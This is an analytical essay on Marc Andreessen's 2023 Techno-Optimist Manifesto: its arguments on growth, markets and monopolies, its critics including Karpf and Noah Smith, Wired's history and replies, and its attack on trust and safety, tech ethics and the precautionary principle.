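# Wired's response to Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

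## What the manifesto says

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted on his firm's website and in his newsletter on 16 October 2023. It sets out techno-optimism, the view that technological progress is the main source of human welfare. Andreessen argues that free markets should drive that progress, with little restraint from governments or anyone else.

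Andreessen began as a programmer. As a student at the University of Illinois, he worked at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where in 1993 he co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers. He then co-founded Netscape, which sold an early commercial browser. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in technology and cryptocurrency companies. He also sat on the board of Meta, Facebook's owner, when the manifesto came out, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023).

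Andreessen had written similar essays before. In "Why Software Is Eating the World", published in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2011, he predicted that software companies would take over large parts of the economy. In "It's Time to Build", from April 2020, he called for new investment in American infrastructure. In "Why AI Will Save the World", a June 2023 essay of almost 7,000 words (Fortune, 2023), he demanded much faster development of AI and dismissed fears about it as an irrational moral panic. Four months later, he made a similar case for technology as a whole in the manifesto.

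### The argument

The manifesto runs to about 5,200 words in 15 parts, much of it in single-sentence paragraphs. The phrase "We believe" occurs 113 times, according to *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (Jones, 2023). Particular claims usually come with a name but no reference. Andreessen closes with a list of 56 "patron saints" in place of citations and tells the reader to read their work. The list includes Adam Smith, Friedrich Hayek, Andy Warhol, the fictional John Galt from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, two men from *Wired*'s founding team, and two anonymous accounts that promote the acceleration of AI.

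Andreessen argues that societies, "like sharks, grow or die." He writes that everything good comes from growth, and that a society without it sinks into zero-sum thinking, infighting and finally collapse. He names only three sources of growth: more people, more use of natural resources, and better technology. He thinks only technology can last, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited. He adds that technology may always have been the only source, because it made larger populations and the use of natural resources possible. In his account, technology produces growth by raising productivity. When people can make more with less, prices fall, and workers and capital move on to more valuable things.

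He then lists problems that inventions have solved: the Green Revolution (the spread of high-yield crops) for starvation, electric light for darkness, and vaccines for pandemics. He concludes that more technology can solve any material problem, natural or man-made. A list of successes is weak support for such a general claim. Karpf, in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, points out that the techno-optimists of the 1990s had already promised a technological answer to environmental problems, and that despite recent progress in clean energy, the trends run from bad to cataclysmic. The manifesto contains a possible reply. Andreessen argues that nuclear fission could have supplied almost unlimited clean energy, but that the United States failed to build the 1,000 plants President Nixon called for in 1973. If he is right, the obstacle was political, and more invention would not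 have removed it.

The manifesto argues that markets are the best way to direct technology. Prices carry information about supply and demand, so a high price draws in entrepreneurs, whose competition pushes it down. Andreessen borrows Hayek's "knowledge problem", the idea that the useful information is scattered among people close to the buyer, where no central planner can collect it. He also borrows the economist David Friedman's claim that people do things for others out of love, for money or under force. Andreessen argues that love does not scale and force has failed, which leaves money. He does not object to welfare spending, since markets create the wealth that pays for it, but he rejects a universal basic income because he thinks people need to be useful. He does not expect technology to destroy jobs for long, because he believes human wants are infinite and there will always be more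 work to do. He expects wages to rise with productivity.

Andreessen argues that technology and markets together form what the philosopher Nick Land called the "techno-capital machine", which spirals upward without end. He adds the futurist Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, by which each advance speeds up the next. He concludes that people should deliberately push technological development forward so that the spiral never stops, a position he calls accelerationism.

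The rest of the economic case is about intelligence and energy, which drive the spiral. Andreessen expects AI to be a "universal problem solver" that also makes human workers more productive. He wants everyone's energy use to rise to the level of the rich countries, and then a thousandfold. He also wants to join intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He does not explain how the loop would work, though presumably cheap energy would power more computing and better AI would find more energy. He expects this to lead to goods as cheap as pencils and a world population of 50 billion or more. He therefore sees anything that slows the process as a grave harm. He describes deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been slowed, as a form of murder, and he lists "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of what he considers a campaign against technology.

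Most of the manifesto's argument depends on its opening premise that everything good follows from growth. If that is true, the only objection to faster growth is that it would lead to slower growth later, so the premise rules out objections based on safety or fairness before Andreessen discusses markets. He asserts the premise in a few lines and does not defend it.

### Monopolies and the 2% estimate

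"Markets prevent monopolies and cartels," Andreessen writes, without giving an example. His reason is market discipline, meaning that a seller whose buyers stay away must improve or leave the market. But buyers can only stay away if they can buy elsewhere or do without, and a monopoly in something they need leaves them neither option. Andreessen comes close to admitting this when he gives monopolies the motto "We don't care, because we don't have to." He also puts monopolies and cartels on his list of enemies, in the same line as regulatory capture (the bending of regulators to the interests of the companies they oversee), though he would have little reason to fight them if markets already prevented them. He may mean that monopolies last only where the state protects them, as many free-market economists believe, but he does not make that argument.

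The economics writer Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto but argued in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* that monopolies do not belong among its enemies. The transistor came out of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, and Google's laboratories did much of the basic research behind generative AI. Both companies had profits large enough to pay for discoveries that would mostly enrich other people. Farrell (2023) points out in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* that Joseph Schumpeter, another of Andreessen's patron saints, also had a theory of the general benefits of monopoly.

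Smith's examples weaken Andreessen's specific claim about monopolies less than his broader view of competition. The government regulated Bell's telephone monopoly for most of its history, which fits the idea that the state keeps monopolies alive, and Smith calls Google a monopoly without measuring its market power. But if Smith is right about where the transistor came from and why, competition is not the only source of innovation, and a lack of it sometimes helps.

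Andreessen's moral defence of profit relies on a finding he attributes to the economist William Nordhaus, that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it creates. The other 98%, he writes, goes to society, which makes innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, supports the figure, giving it as 2.2% for US non-farm businesses over the postwar period, or a ratio of roughly 44 to 1.

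Nordhaus calculated the 2% figure from two estimates. Innovators captured about 7% of the social gain in the first year, and that share then shrank by about 20% a year as patents lapsed and competitors copied the idea or found something better. At that rate, it falls below 1% by the tenth year. He counted only what he called Schumpeterian profits, meaning profits above the normal return on investment and risk. Any ordinary return a company earns on its capital comes on top of the 2%, so Andreessen's ratio leaves out part of what innovators make.

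The figure is also an average over very different industries. Weather forecasters can keep almost none of the gain, because their knowledge is public, while drug companies with strong patents may keep a large part of it. Nordhaus saw some evidence that computer and internet firms kept even less than older industries. This supports Andreessen's argument, though the estimates stop in 2001, before today's largest online platforms took shape. Nordhaus drew a lesson for investors from the stock market value of "new economy" firms, which rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. That rise would have made sense if the firms could keep 90% of the gains from their innovations, but on his estimates they could expect about $400 billion. A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005), extended the calculation to major industries and again found that innovators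 capture only a tiny fraction of the social return.

None of this makes the 2% figure wrong, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Andreessen draws from it. The calculation derives the surplus from productivity, so harms that productivity figures leave out, such as pollution, do not reduce it. It also does not show how the 98% is divided. Farrell, drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, stresses that this depends on politics and on whether workers can organise to claim a share.

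Smith agrees that most of the value of an invention goes to people who did not pay for it, but he concludes that markets left to themselves will produce too little invention, because few people will spend their lives in a laboratory so that others can profit. Governments therefore grant patents, give tax credits for research and pay for much of it directly, as they did with the Human Genome Project and the early internet. This is the more damaging criticism, because Smith shares Andreessen's goal and accepts his evidence, yet still concludes that the state should have a large role.

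### The first reception

Technology executives praised the essay, including Tobias Lütke of the online shopping company Shopify, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the investor Steven Sinofsky. Smith welcomed it as a cure for the gloom of the 2010s. In the introduction to *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, published in the newsletter Faster, Please!, the newsletter's writer had yet to find a word to disagree with. Drezner, in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, agreed with the passage that ties the strength of liberal democracies to their technology, but called the idea old. Andreessen Horowitz evidently still stands by the essay, since on 1 January 2026 it reposted a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answer questions about it.

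In his 2024 book *On the Edge*, the statistician Nate Silver divided the text into about 108 statements and agreed with 84% of them. He thought some of the other statements were exaggerated, and he rejected accelerationism where AI might threaten human survival. The percentage makes him sound closer to Andreessen than he was, because it gives accelerationism the same weight as every other statement, even though most of the other statements are there to support it.

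In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, published in Fortune, Meyer (2023) said he too wanted the abundance Andreessen described. He objected that Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and denies being a utopian, while proposing a particular economic order and near-zero prices for everything. Meyer also doubted that many people hold the views Andreessen attacks. He could name one person with a wholly negative view of generative AI, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and he thought Andreessen had dismissed every position between hers and his own.

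Four days after the essay appeared, Jones (2023) reported in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism* that other critics faulted it for lacking data, historical context and opposing views. She compared it with remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at a conference the day after the essay's publication. Altman's remarks often differed little from Andreessen's in substance but caused far less outcry. Some of the anger was evidently about tone, but Jones thought the more serious problem was that Andreessen left no room for doubt or debate.

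Several writers thought the manifesto's repeated "We believe" sounded religious. Current Affairs' *'Techno-Optimism' is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) likened the essay to a catechism, and the historian Adam Tooze found in it a "faith-based view of history" that served the interests of venture capitalists. Farrell compared it to what Hayek had attacked as the "religion of the engineers", the belief among followers of the French thinker Saint-Simon that an enlightened elite could remake society along rational lines. Saint-Simon's followers glorified the state, while Andreessen glorifies the market and so can count Hayek among his saints. Farrell thinks both creeds tend to treat anyone who opposes a small elite as an enemy of progress. The comparison is persuasive as an account of how the manifesto reads, but it leaves open whether the economic claims are true.

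### The borrowing from Marinetti

In the section "Becoming Technological Supermen", Andreessen paraphrases "a manifesto of a different time and place" without naming it. The source is the 1909 *Futurist Manifesto* by the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who founded Futurism, an art movement that celebrated machines, speed and aggression. Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025) traces the passage to the seventh of Marinetti's numbered maxims. Andreessen keeps the first two sentences, on beauty as struggle and on the aggressive character of every masterpiece. The third demands that poetry be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown, and Andreessen replaces poetry with technology. He names Marinetti only at the end, in his list of patron saints.

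Two days after publication, the blog Global Nerdy (2023) identified the source and accurately described Marinetti as a poet and fascist. In 1919 he co-wrote the *Fascist Manifesto*, the founding programme of Italian fascism, and he was among the movement's first members. Critics could therefore show that Andreessen had borrowed from a future fascist in a passage about violence and listed him as an inspiration, but they did not show that Andreessen holds fascist views. The words he borrowed are ten years older than the *Fascist Manifesto*, and elsewhere in the essay Andreessen counts statism and authoritarianism among his enemies and wants liberal democracies to be strong.

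A better objection to Marinetti's place on the list rests on his 1909 manifesto, not on what he did later. The manifesto called for war for its own sake and for the destruction of museums, which makes him an odd inspiration for an essay that ends with "It's time to build." A contributor to the design magazine PRINT had reposted Andreessen's essay but considered objecting to Marinetti's inclusion because of these calls, seeing him as an extreme case of the modernist urge to destroy what came before instead of building on it.

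## What is known of Wired's response

*Wired* published a reply in June 2023 to Andreessen's earlier essay on AI, not to the manifesto. A search found no *Wired* article from October 2023 devoted to the manifesto, though one may exist. The account below relies on independent sources rather than *Wired*'s own articles, so it covers what the magazine published and how other writers have described it, but not the arguments *Wired* made against Andreessen.

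### The reply of June 2023

*Wired* published Gideon Lichfield's "Marc Andreessen Is (Mostly) Wrong This Time" on 8 June 2023. Andreessen had posted "Why AI Will Save the World" two days earlier, according to *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (Guzman 2023). Lichfield was *Wired*'s editor-in-chief, so his view carried more weight than a columnist's. The title shows that he mostly disagreed with Andreessen, but not why or how much he accepted.

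The piece came out four months before the manifesto, so it cannot have dealt with the manifesto's list of enemies or its patron saints. It is also not a reliable guide to *Wired*'s editorial position in October, because the magazine's publisher, Condé Nast, had named Katie Drummond as Lichfield's successor on 10 August.

### Wired's founders and the Californian Ideology

The manifesto concerned *Wired* more closely than most magazines, because Andreessen names two of its founding team, Louis Rossetto and Kevin Kelly, among his patron saints. Rossetto started the magazine with his partner, Jane Metcalfe, in January 1993, and Kelly was its first executive editor. Rossetto was already a libertarian in 1971, when, as a student at Columbia University, he co-wrote a cover story for the *New York Times Magazine* that presented libertarianism as the creed of a new right.

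Rossetto and Metcalfe spent a year looking for money for *Wired*, and both publishers and venture capitalists turned them down. Nicholas Negroponte, the head of the MIT Media Lab, then agreed to invest. The magazine was soon a success, and in 1995 the *New York Times* compared its place in the culture to that of *Rolling Stone* in the 1960s.

That same year, the magazine *Mute* published "The Californian Ideology," an essay by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two media theorists at the University of Westminster. The title was their name for the outlook they saw in *Wired* and in Silicon Valley more widely. They argued that it joined the bohemian culture of San Francisco to the ambitions of high-tech entrepreneurs, and that people from the left and the right could share it because both distrusted the state and expected computer networks to move power from governments to individuals. Barbrook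 later argued that in practice it combined economic progress with social immobility.

Rossetto replied in *Mute* that Barbrook and Cameron's essay showed "profound ignorance of economics". He blamed Europe's weakness in technology on high taxes and on governments that poured public money into failed projects with companies such as Siemens and Philips. Andreessen later made a similar case against the state. The journalist David Hudson accepted much of the essay's criticism but thought Barbrook and Cameron had mistaken *Wired*'s position for that of a whole industry, in which people held many different views.

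Rossetto's company tried twice in 1996 to sell shares to the public and failed both times. Its new investors later forced him out. Condé Nast bought the magazine for $90 million in 1998, 25 years before Andreessen wrote his manifesto. His tribute is therefore to the *Wired* of the 1990s, under its previous owners.

### Karpf's argument from the archive

Dave Karpf has read through *Wired*'s archive for a book on the history of the digital future. In his response to the manifesto, Karpf argues that Andreessen is repeating what Rossetto said in the magazine's early years. Rossetto claimed that the media and the government were scaring people away from the internet to protect their own power, and that only a culture of pessimism could hold technology back. He was still calling for "militant optimism" in 2018. Karpf finds similar themes in the work of Kelly, Stewart Brand and Peter Schwartz,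 who were also prominent optimists in the 1990s.

Karpf is more forgiving of the optimists of the 1990s than of Andreessen. The Cold War had just ended, and nobody yet knew how well global capitalism would work without a rival. The commercial internet was so new that people could judge it only by its potential, and the technology industry was still small. By 2023 the internet had a thirty-year record, and the industry included companies worth more than a trillion dollars. Karpf complains that the industry's leaders had not changed a single belief in response. He calls their optimism a "shield" because it leads the public to judge them by their ambitions rather than their results.

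Karpf also rejects Andreessen's portrayal of himself as challenging the status quo. He writes that techno-optimism has been the dominant view throughout his adult life. Magazines put founders on their covers, while the government stopped regulating technology monopolies and cut taxes for the wealthy. Even the "techlash", the turn against the big platforms in the late 2010s, did little to reduce their wealth or influence.

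Noah Smith, who complains on Noahpinion about the gloom of the 2010s, reads those years differently from Karpf. Both can be right, because Smith is describing the public mood and Karpf is describing who held money and power. Andreessen attributes the mood to people having been lied to. Karpf asks who could have lied to them, when Andreessen's peers run the largest companies and some own media companies. He thinks the public trusted the technology industry for three decades and lost that trust through experience.

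Karpf bases this on his own reading of the period and gives few figures, and his evidence is stronger on some points than on others. The optimists were right about the scale of the change. When *Wired* first appeared, fewer than 10 million people used the internet, and few outsiders expected the industry to grow as large as it did. Karpf does not dispute this, but he objects to what the optimists said would follow from it.

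Some of the environmental progress that optimists promised has recently come about through clean energy, but Karpf gives governments much of the credit. In his view, Tesla would not exist without California's emissions trading scheme, and the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, is mainly a very large subsidy for clean energy. A defender of Andreessen could accept all of this and still maintain that technology is solving the problem, but that would not support Andreessen's view that markets should direct technology with little interference.

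The optimists also promised that everyone would share in the growth. Karpf answers that deregulation and low taxes on investment have left the largest wealth gap since the 1920s. This shows that the gains were very unequal, which is serious, but not that people with little wealth gained nothing. Testing Andreessen's prediction that wages will rise with productivity would require figures on wages. Karpf comes closer to addressing how ordinary people fared when he discusses housing. Old issues of *Wired* occasionally mention home prices, and he finds these passages grim to read because people could still afford to buy a home. A defender of the optimists would probably blame restrictions on building, which the technology industry did not cause.

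Karpf's most damaging example concerns Andreessen's own firm. For three years Andreessen Horowitz promoted Web3, a proposed version of the internet built on cryptocurrency technology. It invested early in the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a collection of digital artworks, and in the online game Axie Infinity. Karpf writes that ordinary investors lost their life savings in 2022 while the firm's early stakes probably paid off. He calls the ventures Ponzi schemes without trying to prove it, but the example doesn't depend on that charge. If he is right about the losses, people had good reason to want more regulation of such investments, even if nobody had lied to them about technology.

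A defender could also say that the past thirty years were never a test of free markets. Andreessen blames the failure to build nuclear plants on politics, and Karpf himself stresses the state's role, writing that public money built Silicon Valley during the Space Race and that venture capital grew out of changes to tax policy in the 1970s. This is a fair reply to Karpf's remark that "unchecked markets" have failed, because by his own account the markets were not unchecked. But it would also mean that Andreessen could not credit free markets with the successes of those years.

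The disappointments of the internet give people a reason to ask for better evidence about AI and nuclear power than they accepted in the 1990s, though they do not show that these technologies will disappoint too. Andreessen offers very little such evidence. Karpf observes that Andreessen asks almost nothing of the public except belief, and compares this to clapping for Tinker Bell.

### Bill Joy's warning

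*Wired* also published warnings, even during the dotcom boom, when internet companies were attracting enormous investment. The best known is "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", from April 2000, by Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of molecules) could threaten humanity's survival.

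Joy thought these technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they would be easier to obtain. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a large government's resources, but a single person might one day be able to engineer a plague. He also worried that computers would become more intelligent than people, and that the rich might control the robots and, through them, everyone else. He wanted scientists to refuse to work on technologies that could do such harm, an idea known as relinquishment.

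Much of the argument over the manifesto had already appeared in the replies to Joy. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose Law of Accelerating Returns Andreessen borrows, asked whether society should tell cancer patients that it was cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the technology. Andreessen argues similarly that slower AI would cause deaths. This is a good objection to a general ban but a weaker one to limits on particular kinds of research, which might leave most treatments untouched.

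The legal scholar John McGinnis objected in 2010 that relinquishment would not work for AI, because researchers could easily hide their work and governments could not verify that others were keeping to an agreement. He preferred to speed up work on AI that would be friendly to humans, so that it arrived before more dangerous kinds. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision for predicting the effects of technology without considering how society would respond. Karpf makes a similar complaint about Andreessen, though Andreessen's predictions are hopeful and Joy's were bleak.

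Joy's essay supports Hudson's point that there was more than one view of technology in that world. It does not show that *Wired* itself was sceptical, because Joy was an outside contributor and editors often print views they do not share. The essay is weaker evidence against Karpf's argument, which is mainly about Rossetto and his allies, because Rossetto had left two years before it appeared.

### The later editors

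In March 2026, Karpf described how *Wired* had changed under each of its seven editors-in-chief. In Rossetto's time, he writes, the magazine treated business leaders as heroes and government officials as villains. Under Katrina Heron, who edited it from 1998 to 2001, it was less ideological, but its coverage was as fawning as that of the business press. Issues ran to 300 or 400 pages, half of them advertisements. Chris Anderson, who edited it from 2001 to 2012, returned it to techno-optimism, with less of Rossetto's politics but plenty of enthusiasm for Silicon Valley. Under Scott Dadich, from 2013 to 2016, the magazine sometimes tried to take politics and social issues seriously, but Karpf thinks most of these attempts failed.

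Karpf dates the real break to Nick Thompson's editorship, from 2017 to 2020, when *Wired* began to publish confrontational, well-sourced reporting on the big platforms and technology billionaires began to dislike it. *Wired* was also critical under Lichfield, from 2021 to 2023, but Karpf finds that work a little odd to read now. It examined Web3 and digital collectibles with great care, when in hindsight it could probably have just dismissed them.

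If this history is right, *Wired* had been critical of Silicon Valley for about six years when the manifesto came out, so a favorable response would have been surprising. That is a guess based on the magazine's general outlook, and it doesn't show what *Wired* actually published. Karpf also admires the current magazine and urges his readers to subscribe, so his ranking of the editors is not neutral.

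Other sources confirm the magazine's current position, but not every step that led to it. Roush (2026), in *How Drummond has remade Wired*, quotes a *New York Times* profile in which outside critics complain that the magazine has strayed too far from its techno-optimist roots. Drummond strongly disagrees. Her staff believe that technology journalism exists to hold powerful companies and people accountable, according to *No Fanboys Need Apply* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). In an interview with Status, Drummond said that there could never be enough reporting on an industry with so much money and power, and suggested covering Silicon Valley as constantly as the *New York Times* covers the White House.

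The change may also have a commercial side. Drummond has said that a publication can now stand out only by breaking so much news that readers cannot do without it. Heron's *Wired* was published during an advertising boom, while Drummond's is trying to attract loyal subscribers, who have less reason to want flattering profiles of executives. Karpf does not separate this motive from a change of conviction, and both could easily have contributed.

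Some investors would like the old *Wired* back. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the defence technology company Anduril, wrote in early 2026 that the magazine still had good journalists but they were working on the wrong stories. "The question is who owns the building," he added. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, liked the idea of buying the magazine. Tan thinks that great technology journalism creates the intellectual conditions for investment and progress, which is close to what Rossetto wanted from *Wired* in 1993. His view also fits the manifesto, because Andreessen believes that pessimism holds technology back, and a sceptical magazine would contribute to that.

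## Why "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" were named as enemies

Andreessen blames far more than journalism for pessimism about technology. In "The Enemy", a late section of the manifesto, he describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has gone on for six decades under twelve names. They include "existential risk", "Precautionary Principle", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". They also include sustainability, ESG (judging companies by their environmental, social and governance record) and degrowth, the proposal that rich economies should shrink.

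Andreessen groups very different things under one heading. Trust and safety is a job inside companies, and tech ethics is a field of study and practice. The precautionary principle is a rule that people should restrain a possibly dangerous activity until they have evidence that it is safe. An existential risk is a hazard that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Someone can reject a rule or close a department, but the main question about a hazard is how large it is. Grouping them lets Andreessen dismiss them all with a single argument, when each would need its own.

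### What trust and safety teams do

Trust and safety teams set and enforce an online company's rules against abuse, fraud and harmful content. Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest case. When someone uploads a picture, software computes a numerical fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Resizing the picture barely changes its fingerprint. If they match, the company removes the picture and, in the United States, must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which alerts the police. New images match nothing on file, so companies also need software to flag suspicious pictures and people to check them. Fraud teams look for signs such as dozens of new accounts sharing one payment card, and must adapt as fraudsters change their methods.

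Trust and safety work goes back to the web hosts of the 1990s. In an interview with the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman, Tech Policy Press recalled an essay by Ethan Zuckerman, who developed trust and safety at the hosting company Tripod and kept running into new legal questions. The profession organised much later. *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (Jackson, 2025) reports that two former Facebook employees founded the Integrity Institute for trust and safety workers in 2021, and that the first TrustCon, a professional conference, followed in 2022.

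Tech ethics covers broader questions about how people should design and use technology. A trust and safety worker decides whether a post breaks the rule on harassment, while an ethicist might ask whether the company should promote posts because they make people angry. AI safety is the effort to prevent accidents, misuse and catastrophic harm from AI systems, for example by testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The three fields overlap in cases such as teenagers using an image generator to make sexual pictures of a classmate, but they employ different people and rely on different arguments.

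### The argument, step by step

Andreessen argues against the twelve names in only a few lines of the manifesto, though he expanded on his argument soon afterwards in an interview with Faster, Please!. He says these ideas demoralise society, descend from discredited ones and slow technology down, which reduces welfare and causes deaths.

In the interview, Andreessen blames the demoralisation campaign on journalists, politicians, think tanks, activists and some company executives. He says building something new is hard, and harder when people call you evil for trying. But he thinks most of the public loves technology, and recalls a survey in which trust in big tech fell only from about 72% to 70% after critics turned on it. He concludes that the problem is elites, who set policy and can stop projects. If so, the campaign has mostly failed with everyone else. His evidence about founders is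 what they tell him, which may well be accurate, but a team that removes scam advertisements is not calling any founder evil.

The manifesto calls these ideas "zombie ideas, many derived from Communism". Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023), written by a self-described techno-optimist who agrees with 60 to 70% of what Andreessen says, replies that "basically none of them" are. This is surely right about trust and safety, which developed in American web companies only about thirty years ago. Andreessen also weakens his own claim in the interview, where he traces hostility to progress back to communism but recalls that people once argued for communism on the grounds that technological progress would finally make it work. He has a better case with degrowth, which does attract many opponents of capitalism. But a company has the same reason to remove abuse images regardless of who first proposed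 it.

It is partly true that trust and safety and tech ethics slow technology down. Reviewing a product takes time, and Techdirt concedes that people sometimes take caution too far. But the blog mainly argues that, in the longer run, a company that harms people provokes a backlash, and governments then impose restrictions that early care would have avoided. Companies have certainly used trust and safety work to fend off outside control. Citron and Waldman write in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that for decades American technology firms resisted accountability for abuse by their users by pointing to their own moderation.

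In a reply to Noah Smith, Karpf gives the example of a driverless Cruise car that hit a pedestrian in California the same month the manifesto came out, then drove on for another 20 feet. Karpf writes that Cruise then lied to regulators, who ordered it to halt all operations in the state. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding. Cruise also had large financial losses, but losing the regulators' trust took its cars off the road more completely than a safety department would have.

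Trust and safety workers themselves doubt that they can restrain their companies. By July 2025 companies had cut the work sharply, and Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* describes waiting more than half a year for one leader in the field to object in public. In Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out*, many of those who explained their silence believed they had no leverage over their companies. A Tech Policy Press discussion of Citron and Waldman's paper credits social pressure and the threat of regulation for many of the field's most important achievements. The field was stronger when Andreessen wrote the manifesto, but if its strength always depended on outside pressure, it was unlikely to slow technology as a whole.

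Andreessen borrows the French economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the seen and the unseen to argue that delay causes deaths. People notice the harm a new technology does, but not the patient who died because a drug came ten years late. He is right that people overlook such deaths. But much of the benefit of safety work is also unseen, as when a pensioner keeps her savings because a fraud team blocked a scam she never heard about. Meyer raises the lives that AI could end, which belong in the same calculation. The argument may hold for AI in medicine, but it gives no reason to oppose removing abuse images from a social network, which doesn't delay any drug.

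Karpf objects to the idea that people can only speed technology up or slow it down. AI will develop differently if the largest profits come from military uses rather than laboratory science. A government could pay for more chip production while also protecting patients' privacy and requiring audits of the systems its agencies buy. That policy would speed AI up in one respect and restrain it in another, so it doesn't fit Andreessen's choice between acceleration and deceleration.

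### The nuclear example

Andreessen's main example of the harm caused by caution is civilian nuclear power. He writes that the precautionary principle "was invented to prevent" its large-scale use, and calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. The usual history instead traces the principle to West German environmental policy in the early 1970s, where air pollution was a leading concern.

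In the Faster, Please! interview, Andreessen describes the precautionary principle as a ban on any technology that nobody has proved harmless. He calls it a "universal solvent" because opponents can always allege some harm. His objection is decisive against a rule that strict, since nobody could prove fire harmless either. But governments agreed on a milder version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government can follow that rule and still consider what people would lose by doing without a technology.

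Caution about nuclear power did a lot of harm. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, mainly through air pollution, and it also warms the climate. Countries that, out of caution, burned coal when they could have built reactors therefore had deaths they could have avoided. Andreessen also cites the millions of people who die each year from the smoke of wood and other fuels burned at home. But most of those households are poor, and many lack reliable electricity, so more American reactors would have done little for them.

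Andreessen also oversimplifies what went wrong. He says President Nixon created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then approved no new plant for 40 years, but Gerald Ford signed the law that created it, in 1974. The commission approved no new construction between 1978 and 2012, but it allowed dozens of reactors already under way to start operating.

Techdirt blames the careless early deployment of nuclear power, which led to the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 and then to excessive caution. The dates do not fit this account well. As an anonymous reader commented below the article, American reactor costs had begun to rise around 1970, when a new environmental law let opponents delay projects in court. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become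 expensive. The accidents made things worse, but Andreessen has a fair case that over-strict rules had already done some of the damage.

The lesson from nuclear power does not carry over to content moderation. When a regulator refuses to license a nuclear plant, the plant isn't built and people burn coal instead. Moderators work on a service that is already running, and without them people get the same service with more fraud and abuse. If moderators remove a post by mistake, the company can restore it the next day, but nobody can undo the harm from thirty years of coal smoke. Moderators also have to deal with fraudsters who look for weaknesses in their defences, a problem that reactors don't pose. A closer parallel would be a law that forced companies to check every post before publication, which could well keep small firms out of the market. Companies moderate partly to avoid such laws.

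### Andreessen's complaint about speech

Andreessen seems to have been concerned with control of speech, though much of what trust and safety teams do is fight crime. Further down the manifesto's list of enemies, he attacks "speech control and thought control" and says that people are using George Orwell's *1984* as an instruction manual. He had already warned of "thought police" in his June 2023 essay on AI and, as Fortune reported, likened guardrails on AI there to content moderation on social media.

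In December 2024, Andreessen apparently made the link to trust and safety directly. MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative advocacy group, paraphrases him as saying that censors disguise their work with names like "trust and safety", and that there are sometimes as many censors as engineers. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, a Free Press interview from that month, he called AI censorship "a million times more dangerous" than social media censorship.

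The best reason for Andreessen to put trust and safety on the list is that the department that removes abuse images often also enforces rules on misinformation and hate speech, where the right answer is politically disputed and a mistake can silence someone who was right. But that is a reason to change those rules, and a company with narrower rules would still need people to enforce them. Andreessen also did not make this argument in the manifesto, which mentions speech control and trust and safety in separate passages without connecting them.

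Andreessen writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". VentureBeat understandably took him to be attacking trust and safety and tech ethics teams, since people who work in departments named after these ideas would probably lose their jobs if the ideas were defeated. Later in the same section, he describes people "captured" by these ideas as suffering from resentment, bitterness and rage. That is milder than calling them wicked, but he is still describing their state of mind instead of answering their arguments.

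### The charge of inconsistency

Axios accused Andreessen of not believing his own list of enemies. He sat on the board of Meta, which has a large trust and safety workforce, and his firm, a16z, has a written code of ethics. The code is weak evidence because a16z says it is an investment adviser registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires all such advisers to have one, largely to police their staff's personal trading. His seat on Meta's board is stronger evidence because a director shares responsibility for how the company is run. Even so, a director can accept that a department is necessary and still think it oversteps.

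Axios suggested that Andreessen put the terms in quotation marks to signal that they were sound ideas that companies and governments had taken too far. But people disagree about where "too far" begins, and someone with poor judgement could use the manifesto to excuse their conduct. Axios gave the example of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was then on trial for fraud. Andreessen's firm had never invested in FTX.

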